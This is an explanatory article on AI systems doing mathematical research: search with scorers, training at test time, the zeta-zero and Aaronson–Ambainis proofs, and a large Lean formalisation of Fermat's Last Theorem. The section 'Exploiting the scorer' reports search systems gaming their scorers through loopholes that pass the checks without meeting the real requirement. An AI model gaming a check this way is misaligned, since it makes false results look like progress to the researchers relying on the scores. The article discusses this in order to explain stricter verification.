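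Davis pointed out that the practical gain was doubtful. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the new scheme can be slower than Strassen's for real matrices. It also did not advance the theory of multiplying very large matrices, where researchers already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37, although these are too unwieldy to use.

| Result | Multiplications | Exponent |
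|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method, 2-by-2 | 8 | 3 |
| Strassen (1969), 2-by-2 | 7 | 2.807 |
| Strassen's method applied twice, 4-by-4 | 49 | 2.807 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025), 4-by-4 complex | 48 | 2.792 |
| Best upper bound for all sizes in 2024 | – | about 2.371 |
| OpenAI's theorem for all sizes (2026) | – | exactly 2.25 |

### The exponent is 9/4

The larger question is how low the exponent can go with any method. It cannot be below 2, because the product matrix has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. OpenAI answered the question in about two months with AI-generated proofs. It brought the upper bound below 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes what OpenAI released and how much of it the Lean version covers. Several outside researchers then proved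 the October result in their own ways. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit method.

On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can beat an exponent of 9/4. The 111-page proof is by contradiction. A faster method could be used to repeatedly shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem. OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in Lean for methods that do not use division. Strassen showed in 1973 that division cannot lower the exponent for real or complex numbers.

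An AlphaEvolve search could not have established the lower bound, which applies to every possible method for matrices of every size. A scorer can confirm that a particular scheme works, but each working scheme proves only that the exponent is *at most* some number, and no list of scored examples covers every method. A search among small schemes was also far from reaching the upper bound. To get an exponent as low as 2.262 from 4-by-4 matrices, AlphaEvolve would have had to reduce the number of multiplications from 48 to 23.

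The theorem's lower bound is also weak for small matrices. For any *n*, the bound is *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which means at least 12 for 4-by-4 matrices. A scheme with fewer than 48 may still exist, and a scored search is a sensible way to look for it.

### Training the model during the search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve show the language model earlier programs in its prompt but keep its weights, the numbers set by training, fixed. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TTT-Discover that keeps training the model on the single problem it is trying to solve. After each round of attempts, the system adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

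Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, which is the wrong aim for breaking a record. Suppose the record is 1.0. Model A always scores 0.9. Model B scores 0 in 99 attempts out of 100 and 1.1 in the other. A has a far better average, but only B can set a record. TTT-Discover instead maximises

log E[*e*^(β*R*)],

where *R* is the score, E is the average over attempts and β controls how much the best attempts count. With β = 30 this comes to 27 for A and about 28.4 for B, so training would favour B. The researchers found that no single β worked well for every task, so the system adjusts it as it goes. The system also chooses which earlier solutions to build on. It prefers those that have led to high scores but keeps returning to ones it has rarely tried.

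Each run had 50 rounds of 512 attempts with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. At an average of 16,000 tokens per attempt, a run produced about 410 million output tokens, and it cost around $500. OpenAI's 88-hour Navier–Stokes effort used over 300 times as many tokens. The part of each run that had to happen in sequence was short. At 70 tokens a second, writing 50 attempts one after another, one from each round, would take about three hours, plus the time for scoring and training.

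TTT-Discover set records on almost all the problems the researchers tried. The problems included a number theory problem previously attempted with AlphaEvolve, making a program run faster on two graphics processors, an AtCoder programming contest, and removing noise from measurements of single cells.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
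| Program on an A100 processor (microseconds) | 4,531 | – | 2,198 |
| Program on an H100 processor (microseconds) | 1,371 | – | 1,161 |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 39 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Single-cell noise removal (higher is better) | 0.64 | – | 0.71 |

On the number theory problem, AlphaEvolve had beaten the human record by 0.000003, and TTT-Discover, using a model that anyone can download, beat AlphaEvolve by 0.000048. How much of the gain came from changing the model's weights is unclear. The researchers gave OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, the same number of attempts, but its long prompts filled the context window and cut off many of its answers. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system, which keeps the model's weights fixed, and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

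*When Agents Slow Down*, a September 2026 study of how agents use their budgets, includes a smaller trial of the same training method, with six runs of a 20-billion-parameter model on 16 high-end graphics processors. Five runs completed 40 rounds, using between 7.6 and 17.3 million tokens each. The researchers excluded the sixth because the scoring service failed on every submission.

### Exploiting the scorer

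A scorer that works but is slightly wrong can do more damage, because the results look like progress. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve find loopholes in their scoring programs and called this a "cheating phenomenon". For instance, some problems require a function that is never negative, but a program can test only a finite number of points. A function that dips below zero between those points may score better than any valid function. Loopholes also appeared where the scoring relied on a cheap language model that made mistakes.

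A verifier that accepts wrong answers is a problem in any search with many attempts, and reusing high-scoring programs in prompts makes it worse. If a program exploits a loophole and scores highly, the software is more likely to include it in later prompts, and the model then tries to improve it. If the system also updates the model's weights, training would make the model more likely to use the loophole. A larger budget gives the search more chances to find such flaws.

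The remedy is to check the final result more strictly than the search did. Rounding the matrix schemes to exact numbers and the Lean proof for Kakeya sets were both such checks. Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, about using AlphaEvolve in theoretical computer science, says that a result needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert who certifies it.

### Problems with no useful partial score

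Hill climbing also needs a scorer that rates near misses above hopeless attempts. One of the 67 problems was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch, does not improve when two cylinders move closer together without touching. When the researchers used the distances between cylinders instead, the search was faster and more successful.

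For many open questions, nobody knows a score like that. Lean rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects nonsense, and counting the finished steps would not show whether the missing one is possible. Training during the search has the same problem, because if every attempt in a group gets the same score, TTT-Discover's formula weights them equally and the model learns nothing from the scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore chose only problems whose scores can improve by small amounts. AlphaEvolve also left out problems that need manual experiments.

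### The elliptic curve record

The search for elliptic curves of high rank has an excellent verifier but very little to guide it. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rational points are the solutions in which *x* and *y* are both fractions. The rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the rational points, not counting points that generate only finitely many others. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. A list of 30 independent points proves that a curve has rank at least 30, and a computer can easily check the list. But curves with very similar equations can have very different ranks, so slightly changing the coefficients of a high-rank curve is not much help in finding a better one.

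Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, a curve of rank at least 30 appeared on 20 August 2026 and one of rank at least 31 three days later. Both are credited to an internal Anthropic model, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell of Anthropic. By mid-October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, had a curve of rank at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), a page on Andrej Dujella's list of records, gives its 32 points.

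Epoch AI had included the problem, in its lowest tier of importance, in the hope that an AI would need a useful new idea to solve it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reports that this did not happen. All the new curves came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a suitable surface to get a family of promising curves. For decades people had known of only one surface that works, and Li did find several more. The rest was search. Li estimates that he and others have looked through about 10^19 curves, and they have found three of rank at least 32.

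Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high, and finding more curves one at a time will not settle the question. Blair Butler, who helped to find one of the three, thinks settling it would take a new idea. Lewis Combes, who worked with Butler, had half expected new records every week after August, which would have suggested that someone had found a general method. Records did not come that often, and Combes saw no sign that any person or computer had such a method.

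## Two runs of one and a half and three days: zeta zeros and a quantum computing conjecture

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and similar systems need a score that rewards partial success, and most unproved theorems have no such score. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a long run without one, in which a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude and about 60 subagents worked for a day and a half and did not prove it, but they proved a different theorem about the Riemann zeta function. Three months later the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. The system produced its first complete proof on the third day.

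### What Claude proved about the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. Its zeros are the inputs for which it returns zero, and they determine how the primes are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that every zero, apart from a simple, well-understood family, has a real part of exactly 1/2. On a graph these zeros would all lie on one vertical line, the critical line. This was still unproved in August 2026 (a proof came that November), but mathematicians had shown that a certain share of the zeros lie on the line.

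That share had grown slowly. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros are on the line, and Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that they make up a positive share of the total. Norman Levinson reached one third in 1974 with a new method. Every later record came from refining his method, and the last one, in 2020, was 5/12 (just over 41.6%).

*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) raised the share to two thirds by a different method. The theorem covers zeros with imaginary part between *T* and 2*T*. For any margin, however small, the share of these zeros on the line is at least two thirds minus that margin once *T* is large enough. A better choice of test functions raises two thirds to 0.6725, the 67.2% that Anthropic announced.

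The proof combines two existing lines of work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery used the primes to calculate a statistic about pairs of zeros. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the statistic implies that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning not repeated like the double root of *x*² = 0. Farzad Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed that the calculation works without assuming the hypothesis. Montgomery's conclusion still needed it, because zeros off the line can make negative contributions that upset the count. Goldston and Suriajaya had asked in print what would follow if someone could remove that assumption.

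The other line of work came from Enrico Bombieri, who in 2000 connected zeros off the line with negative eigenvalues. A matrix's eigenvalues are a list of numbers that can be positive, negative or zero. Claude put the information about *N* zeros into one large matrix. Each distinct zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair also adds at most one positive eigenvalue, even though it accounts for two of the *N* zeros. By Montgomery's calculation, the eigenvalues add up to *N* and their squares add up to 4*N*/3, ignoring small errors.

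A standard inequality then says that at least *N*² ÷ (4*N*/3) = 3*N*/4 of the eigenvalues are positive. Suppose there are *s* distinct zeros on the line and *p* pairs off it. Then

*s* + *p* ≥ 3*N*/4 and *s* + 2*p* ≤ *N*.

Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives *s* ≥ *N*/2, so at least half of the zeros are on the line. This was Claude's first version of the result, and it already beat the record. A sharper inequality, which uses both the number of contributions and their sizes, raised the proportion to two thirds.

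### A day and a half of work

Jarred Sumner, the member of staff who started the run, is not a mathematician. In a first session, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas for proving the hypothesis, and none worked. Sumner began a second session by telling Claude to resume and take "a big leap of faith". Claude at first declined, replying that the 106 ideas left from the earlier work were all restated known theorems, statements equivalent to the hypothesis, numerical checks that proved nothing, or near-tautologies. When Sumner pressed it, Claude agreed to continue on the understanding that it would report honestly whatever survived review.

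It then sent out 23 research agents at once, each with a different line of attack. Each agent had to write out its chain of reasoning and name the first step it could not justify. It also had to test its idea on functions that resemble the zeta function but have zeros off the critical line, because any argument that proved the hypothesis for one of those functions would have to be wrong. Most agents returned clear explanations of why their approach failed.

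The successful idea came from an agent called E2, whose record is in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026). On the evening of 3 August, Sumner asked in a short message for "more ideas and directions". Fifteen minutes later Claude listed seven, which it said came from that night's agents' findings, and launched agents on four. E2's task was to bound the number of negative eigenvalues, and so the number of zeros off the line. It started by reading the files of three earlier agents.

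| Time on 3–4 August (UTC) | What E2 did |
|---|---|
| 21:29 | Received its task |
| 22:18 | Concluded that the planned route was empty, because the negative count is zero wherever the primes allow one to compute it |
| 23:48 | Wrote out the argument for one half, counting positive eigenvalues instead |
| 00:23 | Found positive shares of 0.766 and 0.762 in numerical tests, against a predicted limit of 0.75 |
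| 00:48 | Listed ways the result could be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new" |
| 01:03 | Returned the claim and asked for referees |

E2 therefore worked for just over three and a half hours. At 70 tokens a second, it could have written at most about 900,000 tokens in that time, around 3% of the 31 million output tokens that Claude used over the two sessions. Nobody knew at the start that E2's task was the one to set, and Claude arrived at it by using what earlier agents had learned. If someone had given a model that task on the first morning, the result might have come the same afternoon. E2's private reasoning is missing from the exported file, so the record does not show how it got from negative eigenvalues to positive ones. The argument appears after about 37 minutes in which E2 wrote almost nothing.

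The budget of 31 million tokens was small by 2026 standards. A single chain writing 70 tokens a second would produce that many in about five days, and OpenAI's 88-hour Navier–Stokes effort used about 4,000 times as many. Anthropic did not give a cost in dollars.

### How the agents checked the result

The main Claude instance doubted E2's claim. The record had taken decades to reach 41.6%, and Claude wrote that "my prior is that it's wrong". It sent the argument to three hostile reviewers, who could not see one another's work, and assigned each a possible flaw to check. One looked for zeros outside the chosen range that could distort the count. Another checked whether the calculation from the primes implicitly assumed the hypothesis. The third checked the matrix argument and ran it on the functions known to have zeros off the line, where it certified too few zeros on the line rather than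 too many.

All three cleared the proof, and a fourth reviewer repaired the technical approximations. Another agent, which saw only the statement of the calculation from the primes, proved it again in two ways. Anthropic reports that subagents also downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already published the result.

Claude improved the constant from one half to two thirds the next morning, after Sumner asked whether it could go higher. Claude identified two options. The first raised the constant only to 0.5066, but a fresh agent followed the second and found the sharper inequality. Two more reviewers proved the inequality independently, and one hundred thousand random tests produced no counterexample. After ten separate reviews, Claude judged that more of its own checking would add nothing and asked for a human number theorist.

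This was sensible because the reviewers were copies of one model and could share the same blind spots. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof, and the revised version of Claude (2026) credits them with independently rederiving the argument. Eric Easley, also at Anthropic, worked with Claude on a Lean version. Its theorems directly use the standard library's definition of the zeta function and rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Brian Conrey, who held the record from 1989, and Dan Goldston, whose question the theorem answers, read the manuscript.

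### What the encouragement did

Anthropic describes Sumner's messages during the run as mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself", and thinks they helped Claude overcome its early scepticism. In its own, more reserved account, Claude says that encouragement gave it permission to search widely but could not replace verification, and it calls the whole experience "a sample of one".

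According to the records, three messages from Sumner changed the course of the run. Claude had refused to continue until Sumner pressed it, the request for more directions led to E2, and the question about the constant led to two thirds. None of these messages contained any mathematics, so this was not a guided run in the sense of one where a person supplies mathematical or scientific direction, although the paper credits Sumner with having "guided the investigation". The last two messages were ordinary requests for more work that a simple program could have sent on a timer.

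We do not know whether the warmth of the messages mattered. A fair test would restart the same model from the same point many times, with encouragement in some runs and a plain instruction to continue in others. Pressing a model also risks leading it to claim a proof it does not have. Claude's initial objection was correct, since the session did not prove the hypothesis, but Claude had underestimated the chance of finding something else.

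### By-products of a failed attempt

Mathematicians outside Anthropic thought the new theorem was important. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, James Maynard of Oxford said that the problem needed a real new idea and that the AI seemed to have supplied one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT saw the theorem as evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve problems people give it.

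Maynard also said that there was no path from this approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros are on the line would not be enough, because a proportion can reach 100% in the limit and still leave exceptions. The method is also close to the limit of what it can prove, since Claude showed that no argument using the same kind of information can prove that more than 68.2% of the zeros are simple. The facts about the zeta function that the proof uses also hold for some functions that have zeros off the line.

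The transcript suggests that Claude's change of question was less deliberate than in Scientific American's account, which says Claude gave up on the hypothesis and turned to a similar question. Claude was still looking for limits on zeros off the line when E2 noticed that a failed calculation was useful in reverse. Claude began to work on the share of zeros on the line only after E2's claim had held up under its first reviews.

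We can expect such accidents because a broad attempt on a famous problem comes close to many lesser ones. To use invented figures, an attempt with an independent 1% chance of settling each of 200 related questions would settle at least one of them 87% of the time, even if it had no chance of reaching its goal. Most by-products are minor. Claude's other agents, for example, found slightly better limits on zeros in some thin ranges, which would not have made news. Laboratories are also unlikely to announce a run that produces nothing, so we can't tell from one success how often attempts that miss their goal still produce a useful result.

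A by-product also needs different checks. When a run answers the question it started with, specialists already know the question is open and why it matters. Here, Claude had to find out whether its theorem was new, and experts had to judge whether it was interesting.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

PSI's run addressed a question from Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about quantum speedups. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, explains it with a row of closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1. An ordinary computer opens one box at a time. A quantum computer can interact with several at once, though it does not learn everything inside them. When the contents follow a hidden pattern, as in Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring large numbers, the quantum computer may need exponentially fewer looks. Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to know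 whether it could ever have that large an advantage on a yes-or-no question when the contents are random.

They turned this into a question about polynomials. After *T* looks, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with values between 0 and 1 and a degree of at most 2*T*. The degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

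*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃.

Flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of *x*₃ is 0.01. Flipping *x*₁ matters only when *x*₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02.

The conjecture says that if a polynomial of this kind has low degree and its value varies noticeably, then at least one bit has a noticeable influence, however many bits there are. The condition on the degree is necessary. In a majority vote among a million and one bits, the outcome varies as much as possible, but any one bit decides it less than one time in a thousand.

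If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one on most inputs. It reads the most influential bit, puts the value into the polynomial, and repeats until what remains is nearly constant. Before November 2026 the best general bounds on influence shrank exponentially as the degree rose, which was too weak for this. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, showed that some bit has an influence of at least (*v*/*d*)⁷, where *v* is the variance of the polynomial's value and *d* is the degree. The imitation then needs at most

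(4*T*)⁸ / (ε¹⁴δ⁸)

looks, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the fraction of inputs on which it may fail. For ten quantum looks, with both set to 0.1, this is about 7 × 10³⁴. Nobody would use it as a practical method, but it grows as a power of *T* rather than exponentially, which is all the question required.

The theorem concerns the number of looks at the input, not total computing time, and it does not affect Shor's method, which depends on a hidden pattern. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, complained about a widely read post that declared quantum supremacy dead. The result rules out only a kind of speedup that he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist.

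### Three days at Physical Superintelligence

David Turturean of PSI defined the problem, built the scaffold and ran it on the company's machines. Within the scaffold, instances of the model searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised other instances. Turturean's paper attributes all its mathematical statements to AI models. A model also wrote the first draft, which Turturean reviewed and edited.

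According to Turturean's timeline, the instances first brought in older results from probability and combinatorics, including an inequality proved by David Reimer, and decided to look for a version that would apply to "fractional certificates". An ordinary certificate is a set of bits whose values determine the answer. The certificate for a yes input must disagree with the certificate for any no input on at least one bit, because otherwise one input could fit both. If certificates are small, a few bits must be involved in many of these disagreements. Fractional certificates extend the idea to polynomials by giving each bit a weight, so that changing a set of bits cannot change the polynomial's value by more than their total weight.

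Avantika Agarwal and Shalev Ben-David had already shown that low-degree polynomials have fractional certificates with a small total weight. The system still had to prove that small certificates force some bit to be influential. It proposed the central inequality for this step early on, then proved two supporting results, and completed both the inequality and the whole proof on the third day. Turturean later reconstructed this order from the record of the run.

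The first proof had an exponent of 22 instead of 7. PSI then asked the instances to use the intermediate results on related open problems. While working on these, the instances improved the exponent to 11 and then to 7. The improvement to 11 used a method that the system had proposed near the start but had not needed for the first proof. As a by-product, the paper gives a counterexample to a conjecture that Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had suggested as a route to the main result.

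Neither PSI's announcement nor the paper's account of the run gives the number of tokens, the cost or the number of instances. Both also omit how long the run continued after the third day, whether earlier runs had failed, and how much mathematical direction Turturean provided in defining the problem. Aaronson wrote that he did not know how much the scaffold had contributed compared with the model. Outsiders would need the same model's results in a simpler scaffold to judge this.

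### How experts came to understand the proof

People had reason to be careful with this conjecture. In his 2019 blog post *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson welcomed a 19-page proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein that looked very approachable, but they later withdrew it. A similar hidden gap was much less likely in PSI's proof, which came with a Lean certificate. In November 2026, Aaronson said he believed PSI's proof, though he didn't yet understand it, because Lean had accepted it and other experts had gone through it.

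Those experts included Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who in August had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction for quantum computers. Aaronson put them in touch with PSI, which shared the proof and suggested that they write an explanation. Their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), came out within days of the announcement. They took no payment and used Anthropic's public models to help them work through the argument.

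In their version, they keep the key ideas of the original but accept weaker exponents to shorten the proof. They divide it into four main steps and explain which earlier research each one extends. As far as they knew, the central inequality was new even for ordinary certificates. By the end of the month, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) had presented another proof of the theorem.

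### The two runs compared

| | Zeta zeros | Aaronson–Ambainis |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the problem | Sumner, a non-mathematician | Turturean, who also built the scaffold |
| Goal | Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Prove the conjecture |
| Outcome | Missed the goal, proved another theorem | Reached the goal |
| Time | A day and a half, after an earlier session | First complete proof on day three |
| Output tokens | 31 million over both sessions | Undisclosed |
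| Agents | About 60 subagents | Undisclosed |
| Human messages during the run | Encouragement and requests for more work | Undisclosed before the first proof, then a request to try related problems |
| Public record | Paper, Lean code and transcripts | Paper, Lean code and a short timeline |

Claude's run is the better evidence of autonomy because the public transcripts show what Sumner typed. Claude chose every approach and, in the end, the theorem. PSI's system may have worked with even less help once it started, but there is too little public information to confirm this.

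The choice of problem probably affected the outcomes. Sumner picked one of the hardest questions in mathematics, with no known route to a proof. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was also hard, but specialists had recently proved several special cases, and the bound on fractional certificates was already in the literature. Aaronson thought people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given some more years.

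In both runs the later work built on earlier results, as one would expect if the extra time did more than allow extra attempts. But neither run included a comparison with many short, separate attempts at the same total cost. Aaronson was surprised that the conjecture was missing from the large set of AI-generated proofs OpenAI released in October, and assumed OpenAI had tried it. If OpenAI did try and fail, PSI may have succeeded because of a better model, a better scaffold, more time or luck.

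## Two weeks of agent work on a known theorem: the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Three days after Claude found its theorem about zeta zeros, a small team at Anthropic started a much longer run on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. Because the theorem had already been proved, the run tested the agents' ability to keep a very large piece of work consistent rather than their ability to discover new results.

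Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a five-year project to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and checked it. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he writes that the proof follows the early literature faithfully and adds no new mathematics. He was impressed that agents could now formalise thousands of pages of published mathematics in 11 days.

### The size of the job

The agents followed the 1995 account by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor of Wiles's argument, which is a proof by contradiction. If *a*^*p* + *b*^*p* = *c*^*p* had a solution for some prime *p*, then *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*^*p*)(*x* + *b*^*p*) would be an elliptic curve with unusual properties. Wiles's work links such curves to modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Theorems of Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then show that this curve would have to correspond to a kind of modular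 form that does not exist. The agents' version covers primes from 17 upwards, and the smaller cases come from earlier work in Lean.

A paper can cite Mazur's theorem without proving it, but a complete Lean proof has to include its proof, along with much of the theory behind it that Mathlib lacked. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, counts 29,511 theorems in the finished proof and 13 million lines of code. The run produced about 6 billion output tokens, or about 200,000 per theorem, including planning and failed attempts. The work on an average theorem would therefore fit comfortably in a context window of a million tokens, but the whole job would fill about 6,000 of them.

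### A graph of smaller statements

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, reports that they also duplicated one another's work. Previously, a person had kept track of the project. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an earlier trial by a software research company, found that Claude could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager".

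The Fermat run succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform for formal proofs that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia had built. In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain that each theorem has its own card, with the statement in Lean and a description in ordinary language. Nobody can edit the statement once it is on the platform, and its proof goes in a separate file.

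An agent that cannot prove a statement directly can prove it by assuming other statements, even ones nobody has proved yet. These assumptions then become cards for other agents to work on. The links between cards form a dependency graph, which shows what each statement relies on.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. Choose more than half of the 2^*n* corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, and at least one chosen corner has √*n* or more chosen neighbours. The proof splits into three main statements:

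- A certain matrix that records the cube's edges has 2^*n* eigenvalues, of which the largest 2^(*n*−1) all equal √*n*.
- If someone keeps only *m* of the matrix's rows and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least as big as number 2^*n* − *m* + 1 in the original list, counting down from the largest.
- The largest eigenvalue for a set of corners is never more than the largest number of chosen neighbours that any corner in the set has.

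Keeping just over half of the corners means *m* = 2^(*n*−1) + 1, so the relevant eigenvalue is number 2^(*n*−1) in the original list, and it still equals √*n*. Some corner must therefore have at least √*n* chosen neighbours. Lean can check this deduction before anyone has proved the three statements, and three agents can then prove them without reading one another's work. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes another system that also accepts a split only after Lean has verified that the smaller statements imply the larger one.

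In the Fermat run, agents used the graph to decide what to prove next and could search the plain-language descriptions for finished results to reuse. Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon, but people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

### Keeping errors local

If an agent gets each theorem right with probability 99.9% and nobody checks the results, the chance that all 29,511 are right (0.999^29,511) is less than one in a trillion. With a checker, failed attempts never become part of the proof. Even if half of all attempts failed, each theorem would take two attempts on average, and the finished proof would be just as reliable.

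Fixed statements also let an agent on Prove2Me replace a proof without affecting later proofs, which use only its statement. In an ordinary shared codebase, an agent that repairs one lemma can break a distant file that relied on the old version. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), who built LeanMarathon, a system similar to Prove2Me, list this among the main reasons that long formalisations fail.

Agents could still mislead one another in their notes and plans. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's claim about the coefficients of certain functions was wrong, and the second agent dropped the route it had planned. Their time estimates were especially poor. On the morning of day five, they estimated in the shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. Another estimate was too low, with a few days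 given for a lemma that depended on Ribet's theorem, which was itself expected to take months. These mistakes could waste time or distort priorities, but they could not put a false step into the proof.

### When a statement in the plan is wrong

If a card's statement is false, it has no valid proof, so it cannot help prove the final theorem. But it can waste a lot of work, because agents may keep trying to prove it and every argument that relies on it will have to change.

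Prove2Me accepts disproofs as well as proofs. While working on Huang's theorem, one agent built an argument on a statement that another agent then disproved. The first agent posted a corrected version with the missing boundary condition, which completed the whole branch.

Finding a disproof can be slow, so in the Fermat run other agents usually reviewed a statement before any agent tried to prove it. Some false statements still got through. On day nine an agent found that one was false as written, and less than three hours later the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch above it. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review because the reviewer had settled a case by argument instead of calculation. A different agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before any agent had started on a proof.

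About an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to another lemma that had passed review. The reviewer had cancelled a factor where this was not valid. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2, so you can't cancel the doubling and conclude that 1 equals 7. The reviewer rechecked its reasoning, agreed and decided to post a correction.

A card can also be true but mean something different from its description. This would be serious at the top of the graph, but it does not threaten the final result when it happens in an intermediate step, since Lean has checked that the formal statement is strong enough for the argument above it. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of machine-proved formal statements matched the intended mathematics. For its own missions, Prove2Me has a person check the goal, the definitions and the main intermediate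 results. In the Fermat run, the goal was easy to check, and a comparison tool confirmed that it matched Mathlib's statement of the theorem.

### Rechecking the whole proof

The last open statement closed at 10 pm on 17 August, and Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved within seconds. Claude told the team to call it "pending the independent re-check". Prove2Me had checked each statement separately, assuming the statements below it. Such checks can't rule out a circular argument, in which two statements depend on each other.

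The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform, and a day later it built them as a single Lean project. It also ran a checker written independently of Lean's own. A second checker is useful because Lean can have bugs. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports finding one that made a very short, bogus proof of the same theorem appear to pass.

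The agents worked on cards in isolation, which made the proof much longer than necessary. In Claude's own assessment, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files exactly copy material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. A clean build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. The agents also proved the famous theorems only in the special cases they needed, so other projects cannot use them as general results.

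### Summaries, notes and fresh starts

The graph is one of several ways to work past a context limit. The simplest is compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, but if the summary leaves out a condition or repeats a mistake, the model may have no way to notice. A proved card avoids this problem because later proofs need only its statement. An agent can forget the hundreds of lines that proved it without affecting correctness, although it may lose an idea that would have helped elsewhere.

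Starting again with an empty context can also hide old mistakes from the model, such as the planted errors that made some models less accurate in the running-total experiment. A new session needs some record of what to do next, and the work itself can serve as that record. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into processor instructions. The compiler can build the Linux kernel. Its 100,000 lines took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 to write, or about 50 lines and $10 per session.

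Zhang and colleagues keep the record in a single Lean file that contains the proof outline, the plain-language plan and the current state of the work. Their agents review the main statements first, then prove the pieces from the bottom up. The plan can change during the run, unlike Prove2Me's cards.

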